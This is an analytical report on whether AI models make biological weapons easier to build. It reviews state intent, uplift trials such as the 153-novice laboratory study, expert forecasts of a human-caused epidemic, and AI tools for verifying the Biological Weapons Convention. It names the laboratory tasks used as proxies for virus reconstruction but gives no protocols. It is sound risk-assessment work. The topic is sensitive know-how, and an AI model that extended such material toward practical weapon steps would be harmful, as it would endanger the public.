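Even if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, someone still has to want them. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus argue that capability has rarely determined whether governments pursue these weapons. They reject technological determinism, the belief that a technology drives its own adoption regardless of politics, money or institutions.

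By one count, only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with a peak of no more than ten at once in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. The Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands over more than six decades, was an exception. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use of biological weapons since 1900. Biology has advanced enormously since the 1970s, but the number of known or suspected programmes has fallen.

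Cross and Carus attribute this mainly to the weapons' lack of military usefulness, since armies want effects they can aim and control. They give the moral taboo and the treaty ban a smaller role, because states readily renounce weapons that seem useless. Programmes often began because influential scientists promoted them with only a vague idea of what the weapons would be for. Cross and Carus think the remaining demand is for assassination, sabotage and other small covert operations.

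Cross and Carus argue strongly against the claim that better technology must lead to an arms race. The weak point in their argument is the evidence about how many programmes exist. They themselves describe how the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and had little idea of the extent of Japan's, and how US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War. If small programmes are almost impossible to detect, a low count is only modest reassurance. Cross and Carus also acknowledge that capabilities can shape intent. If AI helped to make a weapon that an army could control, it would remove the main reason for the army's past lack of interest.

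The history of states also provides little evidence about terrorists, who may not care whether a disease spreads out of control. Cross and Carus think that only apocalyptic groups would want to cause a pandemic, and report that exhaustive searches have found no such group today. Aum Shinrikyo, which was roughly this kind of group, killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995, but its attempted biological attacks failed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a group can have the intent without the skill, and that chemical and biological weapons need separate estimates.

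### How specialists picture the future

The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 AI and biology specialists in June 2025. Yong-Bee Lim, who works on global risk there, wrote a background paper for the meeting on how experts frame future danger. He found that AI experts disagree about which risks to expect. He also found that some biosecurity experts think biological weapons are inevitable, others see formidable barriers, and a third group combines the two views.

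Lim also lists the stories associated with each field. The AI stories are about an arms race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. The biology stories present the field as a source of existential risk, a green alternative to chemical manufacturing and an engine of growth. Laboratory work barely appears in the AI stories. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of the AI stories may take a better model as evidence of a greater weapons risk, while someone used to failed experiments wants to know what happened in the laboratory.

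"Biosecurity" used to mean keeping dangerous materials, equipment and knowledge away from unauthorised people, but some now use the word for much of public health as well. Two experts can give different estimates of "biosecurity risk" because they are estimating different things. Lim warns that hype about new technologies also makes effort rise and fall sharply, whereas disease surveillance and safety testing need steady effort. He wants analysts to study intent as closely as capability, including changes in military doctrine and social norms.

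The specialists at the meeting warned against too much confidence in either a model's impressive answers or today's bottlenecks. One participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. This delay makes it easy for AI specialists to dismiss reassuring studies as out of date. Secrecy makes the disagreement worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties is confidential, and that the law often prohibits the most direct tests.

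### What would count against each side

Researchers could test the importance of tacit knowledge without using dangerous material. If beginners with an AI coach and no human mentor learned a harmless laboratory process with several linked stages, then repeated it at a different site about as reliably as trained staff, that would be strong evidence against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge. Drug companies offer another test, because they regularly move production of vaccines and other biological medicines between factories, much as Soviet officials tried to do with anthrax. If AI sharply shortened these transfers, and the new factories no longer needed visits from experts at the original ones, tacit knowledge would look like a much weaker barrier.

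Brent and McKelvey's case would be weaker if beginners kept failing with guidance that experts had judged accurate, and weakest if an expert could then make the experiment work but couldn't say what they had done differently. It would also be weaker if transfer times barely changed through several generations of better models, or if automated laboratories still needed specialists to rescue most unfamiliar experiments.

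Cross and Carus would have reason to doubt their view if a state turned out to have started a programme because new tools had made the weapons attractive, especially if its army had written a doctrine for using them. Such a programme could take decades to discover, as the Soviet Union's did. The opposing view, that technology will drive states towards these weapons, becomes less likely with every further decade in which biology gets easier and no new programmes appear.

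A few more years without an attack would reveal little about whether AI makes these weapons easier to build, because few people have ever wanted to carry one out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed model or empirical analysis of how access to information changes the risk across the whole chain from planning to harm. That gap limits how much alarm high test scores can justify. It also limits the reassurance from early studies in which AI barely improved people's written attack plans, since a plan tests only the part of the work that people can write down.

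## What do trials, forecasts and expert surveys show about the size of the risk?

In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots about dangerous viruses. The organisers concluded that language models would make "pandemic-class agents widely accessible", but they had no comparison group, so they couldn't know how far the same students would have got with a search engine. Researchers have since tried to measure how much AI helps by giving some volunteers AI and others only the internet.

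### Small studies, mostly on paper

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the studies available by late 2024. None of the studies that compared AI with the internet showed a statistically significant gain, meaning one larger than chance would easily produce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also covers later trials, including two small ones in a laboratory.

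| Organiser and year | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people in 15 teams | Written attack plans | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs, 50 students | Written answers | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Written answers | "Minor uplift", not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
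| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, too small to test |

These results are less reassuring than they look because each group had only five people. If AI doubled the chance of success from 20% to 40%, the expected result would be two successes with AI and one without, a difference that could easily happen by luck.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concludes that the scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but the review also criticises the studies' methods, and concerns can lack support because nobody has tested them properly. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four tests the review lists, so one flawed method could have affected all three. Some of the review's authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which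 gain from lighter rules. But the review's main criticism, that the tests were crude, would apply equally to a company that used such tests to show its model was safe.

Larger studies followed in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. This is strong evidence that AI helps novices solve such problems.

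The multiple does not show how good the novices became. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post written with AI assistance, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. If *Novice Uplift?* is right, the assisted novices still got about five questions in six wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4 and not 4.16, because the published multiple comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks.)

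The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on it, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices evidently failed to ask for good answers or didn't recognise them. A model's own score can therefore be a poor predictor of what a person will achieve with it, even in work done entirely on a screen.

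### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The versions used in the trial had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

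The participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or showed them how the equipment worked. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

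Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had registered this comparison in advance as their main test, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results.

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. With only nine completions, a few people could have reversed the result. If two more participants with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 5.3% without, and AI would have appeared to raise success by almost half.

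The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. They later calculated the trial's chance of detecting smaller effects, using the internet group's low completion rate of 6.6% on the core tasks. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

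The researchers then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. It gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less trustworthy than the registered comparison.

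Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend, and other results support this. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. But growing cells was among the tasks that novices could often do without AI. AI made no clear difference to assembling DNA or producing the virus, where most people failed.

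People can cite the 5.2% and 6.6% to argue that AI did not help novices in the laboratory, or the 1.42 to argue that it made them 40% more successful. Both results come from the same 153 people, and neither is precise enough to show whether AI gives moderate help.

### How far the result applies

The trial's conditions were in some ways easier than those a hostile group would face. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and the participants did not have to hide or combine the separate tasks into one project. The conditions were harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, while a determined group might have years. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

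It also does not apply to trained biologists, whom AI may help more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reasonably concludes from the two February studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But the studies used different people, tasks and measures, so dividing 4.16 by 1.42 would not show how much of the benefit is lost between digital analysis and laboratory work.

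AI may have helped so little partly because participants needed to see techniques, not just read about them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Many participants asked which DNA fragments to use and got incorrect sequences.

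In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of these conversations for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models were often wrong, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, for example by recommending the right fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

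People with newer models should do noticeably better if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but only a little better if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis weakens the optimistic reading of the trial, but it cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody has followed the better advice in a laboratory. Zhang's novices often did worse than the model they were consulting, which is a reason not to assume that people will use good advice well.

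### Trials of newer models

By late November 2026, no completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest equivalent, a small trial that the AI developer Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, to write plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Specialists scored the plans on 14 points that a workable protocol should cover.

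Reflection wanted to know the marginal risk of releasing Beam, which is the danger it would add beyond what people could already do with other models. That is reasonable for a company deciding on a release, but it differs from how much AI helps compared with no AI. A series of models could each add little risk to the one before and still add a lot in total.

The company says that because of the small sample and one extreme result, it "can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. The design can't support that conclusion unless every plan was plainly hopeless, because a sample too small to distinguish the two models is also too small to rule out a useful amount of help from either. Reflection acknowledges that the exercise did not test laboratory skill or whether the protocols would work, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

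Part of the delay is unavoidable. An organiser of the Hong trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says four people worked on it for more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, so the organiser blames a shortage of skilled staff more than a lack of money. The organiser proposes running a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This would work for models that a company can restrict later, but not for those whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

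### The developers' decisions

AI developers have acted before trials were conclusive. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. These thresholds usually cover both chemical and biological weapons, although most published tests concern biology. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because, according to the Hindustan Times, they "could no longer rule out" that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic said it was not trying to be alarmist.

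Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 without determining that the model had crossed the threshold for them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both statements could be true whether the companies thought the chance of such help was 2% or 60%. The decisions show that the companies no longer trusted the tests that had reassured them, but they do not provide an estimate of the risk.

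*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that in Anthropic's own controlled trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was also among the models available to Hong's participants, who showed no significant improvement in the laboratory. Anthropic could reasonably have acted on the planning result, since it had no laboratory trial as large as Hong's at the time. But citing the 2.53 as a measure of how much more dangerous a novice becomes confuses a better plan with a better chance of carrying it out.

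Anthropic's 2026 tests with trained biologists also found a significant improvement in written protocols, although none was fully workable. That is more worrying than a similar result for novices, but the tests do not show how many of the faults a trained biologist would notice and correct in the lab.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

No trial can measure the chance of a disaster, which a minister would want to know when deciding how much to spend on prevention, but people can estimate it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than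 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey by the institute, built around the Hong trial. The survey's 77 participants were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the trial's result, and 65 of them reconsidered their estimates after learning it. The question about 2028 was slightly broader than in the earlier survey because it also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage.

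| Survey | Assumption | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 experts | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 experts | AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| 2025 experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 experts | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later panel | None, before the trial's result | 0.3% |
| Later panel | None, after the trial's result | 0.2% |
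| Later panel | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

A yearly chance of 0.3% means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means about one every 67 years. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the higher chance would mean an average of 1,200 more deaths a year, so a small probability can still justify considerable spending.

The 1.5% forecast was for a world in which AI could match the top team of virologists, which most of the experts thought would not happen until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already 1.5%, five times what they had just said it was. Yet the later panel, surveyed after o3's result, still gave 0.3%.

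The panels had different members, which may explain part of this. People may also have decided, once a model passed the test, that the test meant less than they had assumed. Either way, the 1.5% is what experts in 2025 thought they would believe in a situation they considered distant, so it would be a mistake to quote it as their estimate of the present risk. They also badly misjudged the speed of AI progress, and their baseline of 0.3% may rest on the same misjudgement.

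The experts' answers are also not fully consistent. They gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, although the second would be far more alarming. They may have taken the test score as a sign of broader progress in AI. More probably, people struggle to distinguish between small chances of events that have never happened. In the later survey, the median baseline was 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel put it at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high.

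The later panel also overestimated how often participants would succeed with AI. Its median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for beginners, but the panel had only 17 virologists, so this is only a guess. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The panel expected little change if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Its median forecast was 7% success with AI, rising to 11% by 2030.

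The panel thought that a fivefold advantage from AI in a new trial would only about double the risk of a human-caused epidemic, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They may have been discounting the trial heavily, but the estimate could also reflect accidental laboratory leaks, which Parry and colleagues counted as human-caused. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents account for 0.2 of the original 0.3 percentage points and deliberate attacks for 0.1. If AI multiplied the risk of attacks by five and left the risk of accidents unchanged, the total would be 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7%. Parry and colleagues did not ask for this breakdown, so an official who uses the 0.3% as the risk of bioterrorism may be overstating that risk several times over.

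In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 2025 experts thought that two measures together would bring the risk from 1.25% almost back to the baseline. The first is for AI companies to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against attempts to get round the safeguards. The second is a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The forecast assumes that both measures are in force, which was far from true in 2026, when anyone could download capable models. The study therefore suggests that experts consider the problem manageable, but it offers little evidence that the necessary safeguards are in place.

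### Expert judgement across weapon types

Almost all the forecasts and trials are about biology. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), compared nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for it. Over a year, the researchers interviewed specialists, surveyed them about each stage from research to delivery, and held a workshop to discuss the answers. They chose people who advise governments because, they said, much of the literature is speculative and there are few real cases to study.

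One paper concludes that the combination of AI and WMD "does not yet constitute a revolution but rather a critical period of evolution". It predicts that AI will make work on nuclear weapons more efficient but not make the weapons more accessible. For biological weapons, it predicts new efficiencies but expects the old hurdles to remain, and for chemical weapons it predicts incremental gains. On this view, AI would mostly help those who could already build such weapons to work faster.

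This method covers the whole process, including delivery, which no trial has tested. But people who advise the same governments read the same reports and may share the same mistakes. A word such as "evolution" also fits a wide range of probabilities, so someone who thinks the yearly risk has doubled could accept it as easily as someone who thinks it has barely changed. The 2025 forecasts show that experts' predictions about AI can be off by years even when the question is precise.

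Bajema and Zarka's most useful objection is that analysts rarely ask why anyone would use AI to build these weapons. Like Cross and Carus, they argue that capability alone does not produce a weapon. Considering motive could change how the weapons rank. Biology attracts the most attention when analysts look only at what AI makes easier, because so much of modern biology is already digital. Governments that want nuclear weapons become more important when analysts also ask who is trying, since these governments have the money, staff and patience to use small gains in efficiency.

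### One chain and several numbers

An invented example shows how differently people can describe the same estimate. Suppose again that a biological attack has five stages, this time with chances of success of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The chance of completing all five is 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800. If AI raises the chance at the first stage, planning, from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. If AI instead doubles the chance at every stage, the overall chance becomes 0.0115, or about 1 in 87.

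| Invented case | Chance per attempt | Change | Yearly risk with one attempt in ten years | Yearly risk with ten attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.036% | – | 0.0036% | 0.36% |
| AI improves planning only | 0.18% | 5 times, or 0.14 points more | 0.018% | 1.8% |
| AI doubles every stage | 1.15% | 32 times, or 1.1 points more | 0.12% | 10.9% |

In the second row, an AI model that is good at planning makes an attack five times as likely to succeed, which is an increase of 0.14 percentage points, and more than 99.8% of attempts still fail. Someone who wants to warn the public will quote the fivefold increase, while someone who thinks the danger exaggerated will quote the other two figures. None of these figures alone shows whether the risk is high or negligible, because that also depends on how many people a successful attack would kill. The extra 0.14 points means an average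 of about 1,400 more deaths per attempt if a successful attack would kill a million people, but it hardly matters if the attack would kill ten.

The third row reflects the view of people who expect AI to be transformative. They think it will soon coach beginners, run laboratory equipment and solve problems at every stage, so that modest improvements multiply. Those who see AI as normal technology think improvements will be uneven and that some stages will hardly change. Olvera takes this view in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, pointing out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall. She concludes that an unskilled group will find the whole chain nearly impossible even if AI helps with some of it. Her arithmetic is right, but her conclusion assumes that AI won't much improve the odds at most steps and that the group gets only one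 try at each.

The Hong trial's estimate of 1.42 per task does not support the fivefold increase in the second row, even though 1.42^5 is about 5.8. The ends of the trial's range, 0.74 and 2.62, would give anything from 0.22 to 123 over five stages. The stages are also not independent, because a person who is good at one laboratory task is often good at the next. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' model gave an estimate of 1.32, whereas cubing 1.42 would have given 2.9. The trial also left out obtaining materials and spreading the result, so it provides no estimate of the chances at those stages.

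The last two columns of the table depend on how many groups try, which depends on intent. With ten attempts a year and no AI, the yearly risk is three times as high as with one attempt every ten years and AI that doubles the chance of success at every stage. A forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.36% might be imagining ten groups a year with a 0.036% chance of success each, or one group every ten years with a 3.6% chance. The right response would differ, because screening DNA orders could stop many of the less capable groups, while police might do best to watch for the one capable group.

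People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about the risk. Amodei fears that there are many malicious people of ordinary ability and that one of them will eventually use an easy way to kill millions. David Manheim, who runs a research association concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He answers that most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the skill. Both men could accept any row of the table. Amodei's worry depends only on AI separating skill from the long training that usually filters out people who want to kill, whereas Manheim's doubt holds only if there are very few such people.

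AI could also change the number of attempts. If help with planning persuaded ten times as many groups to try, the increase in the second row would be fiftyfold instead of fivefold. But groups that try only because a chatbot made it look easy would probably be worse than average at every later step, so the increase would be smaller than that. None of the trials could measure AI's effect on the number of attempts, because their organisers chose the participants and paid them to take part.

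## Are AI's promised security benefits estimated as carefully as its dangers?

Researchers have made rough numerical estimates of the danger that AI will help people build biological weapons. Governments also promise that AI will help enforce arms control and make war less deadly for civilians. These promised benefits belong in risk estimates too, because better detection would reduce vulnerability and more careful targeting would reduce harm. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, says AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements" and will reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield. Most researchers would say only that AI could do these things.

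### The proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025, President Trump promised the General Assembly an American-led campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a paper explaining it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, whose writer has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. Trump then left his script to say that AI might be "one of the great things ever" but could also be dangerous, and he gave verification as an example of the good it could do.

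The Biological Weapons Convention needs help. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) calls it essentially a gentleman's agreement, with little money and no useful means of enforcement. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Some specialists now doubt that verification is possible, because biotechnology is dual-use.

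The treaty's main rule, the general purpose criterion, adds to the difficulty. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the rule prohibits everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule doesn't go out of date, because it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But to apply it, an inspector has to judge why a laboratory has something, and satellite photographs and invoices rarely show that.

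Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant". Less than three months later, Russia's procedural objections cut the treaty's annual meeting to one day, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The United States held a lunchtime event about its proposal that day, 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic.

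By then the United States was proposing several tools rather than a single system. A United States (2025) statement in October had invited other countries to help pioneer a "suite" of them. At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these tasks would be useful but would not amount to verification. On verification itself, he said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped questions about how they would ensure that AI worked well enough to verify compliance, and the United States submitted no working paper.

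Talks on verification have advanced anyway. In February 2026, the parties broadly agreed that their 2027 Review Conference should set up a working group on compliance and verification. By the end of their August session, they had settled almost all the text on what that group might discuss, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Nothing is final until they adopt the whole package by consensus, and their last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December. The detailed daily reports on the August session do not mention Trump's system, though delegates did much of their work in private.

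Fluegel accepts the technical objections to the proposal but thinks diplomats should treat it as a political opening. The United States could, for example, supply AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and for their declarations, which would serve both the treaty and Trump's wish to export American AI. This is a good reason to welcome the proposal, but it does not make the promised benefits more likely. The proposal also takes attention away from other work when time is short. One person who attended an American briefing told The Trench's writer that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked substance.

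### What the software could look for

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) base their case for AI on three kinds of data. Models trained on genomes could look for signs of genetic engineering, such as unusual promoters (the stretches of DNA that switch genes on). Software could search commercial records for odd patterns, such as a jump in orders for the media used to grow microbes. It could also combine hospital and environmental data to help distinguish a natural outbreak from a deliberate release.

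All of this is plausible, but the three give no error rate for their claim that AI "dramatically enhances" the detection of violations. Signs of engineering are also common in legitimate biology, so finding them is not enough to identify a weapon. Companies make similar claims about detection. Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

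Annett and colleagues are more open about how a cheater could respond. The cheater could use AI to generate harmless-looking papers and purchases that hide the real ones, or to help design an organism that resembles a natural one. A detection rate measured on people who were not trying to hide would therefore be too high.

Kathleen Vogel, who contrasted the biotech revolution with biotech evolution, points out in *AI and bio-threat assessments* that AI works with information people can quantify or codify, so it cannot evaluate the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work. A software analysis of every protocol sent to the Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk would not have shown that the staff could not yet follow them. AI is also poor at inferring intent, which the general purpose criterion requires.

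A shared verification system would also be hard to train, because there have been few biological weapons programmes to learn from and most of them left few digital records. CBW Events (2025) raised questions about the information such a system would be trained on. Governments would probably want to examine the system before trusting it, and a government that planned to cheat could use that access to learn what the system overlooks.

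Supporters of using AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention have begun to set conditions. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, says that whether AI strengthens oversight of the convention or causes new friction will depend partly on reliable data, human oversight and fair access. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, want purpose-built systems that others can audit, and say that AI cannot replace human judgement about compliance.

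### Ten thousand sites

In a hypothetical example, 5 of 10,000 biological sites violate the treaty, and such a system detects 95% of the violators but wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. It then flags about 5 violators (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about 100 innocent sites (0.01 × 9,995), so about 5 of its roughly 105 alarms are true.

Although the system is very accurate, about 95 of every 100 sites it flags are innocent, because guilty sites are so rare. Most missile warnings would be false for the same reason.

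Inspectors could still benefit greatly. They would find nearly all five violators by visiting the 105 flagged sites, but would probably find none by visiting 105 sites at random (0.05 on average). They could reduce the work further by first asking each flagged site for an explanation, since many would have a simple one, such as a new contract to make vaccines.

The benefit depends heavily on the error rates:

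| Invented case | Alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 105 | 4.75 | 4.5% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 15 | 4.75 | 32% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 505 | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| Violators hide, so it detects 40% and wrongly flags 1% | 102 | 2 | 2% |

A 95% detection rate would be very hard to establish. If researchers had records of 20 known violators and the system caught 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 75% to almost 100%. Even that range assumes future violators will behave like past ones.

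The system cannot replace inspection because an alarm does not show which five of the 105 flagged sites are guilty. Treating every alarm as a finding would mean accusing about 100 innocent laboratories, and the governments responsible for the other five could cite those mistakes to deny the charge. Inspectors would have to visit, ask questions and take samples, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a verification regime as an agreed process for collecting information, analysing it and following up. AI could speed up the analysis, but the convention's members would still have to agree on how to collect the information and follow up.

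### Where inspectors already exist

AI has better prospects in nuclear and chemical monitoring, because the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already have inspectors. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) suggest that machine learning could help analysts notice changes in satellite images of sensitive facilities. Other software could combine weak clues, such as purchases and shipments. Inspectors could also prepare better questions by studying a "digital twin", a computer model of the site they are about to visit.

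They qualify their claims with "may" and "could", and want AI to support human judgement. They also cite technical studies of such tools, including one from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Inspectors would improve the tools as they used them, because each visit would show whether an alarm had been right. A biological system without inspections would get no such corrections.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed Trump's proposal and cited its own use of machine learning against nuclear proliferation. That experience is relevant but may not transfer well to biological weapons. A nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas a dangerous microbe can grow from a tiny sample in equipment that thousands of companies own.

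### Proving an absence

A government that joins a treaty wants to know that its rival has no hidden weapons, but proving that there are none is much harder than finding one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

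Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret weapons site. It searches with software that detects 95% of such sites and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If the software finds nothing, the chance of a secret site falls to about 1.2%. But if the rival hides its sites well and the software detects only 40% of them, the chance falls only to about 13%. The government may not know which detection rate applies, so it may not know how much the result should reassure it.

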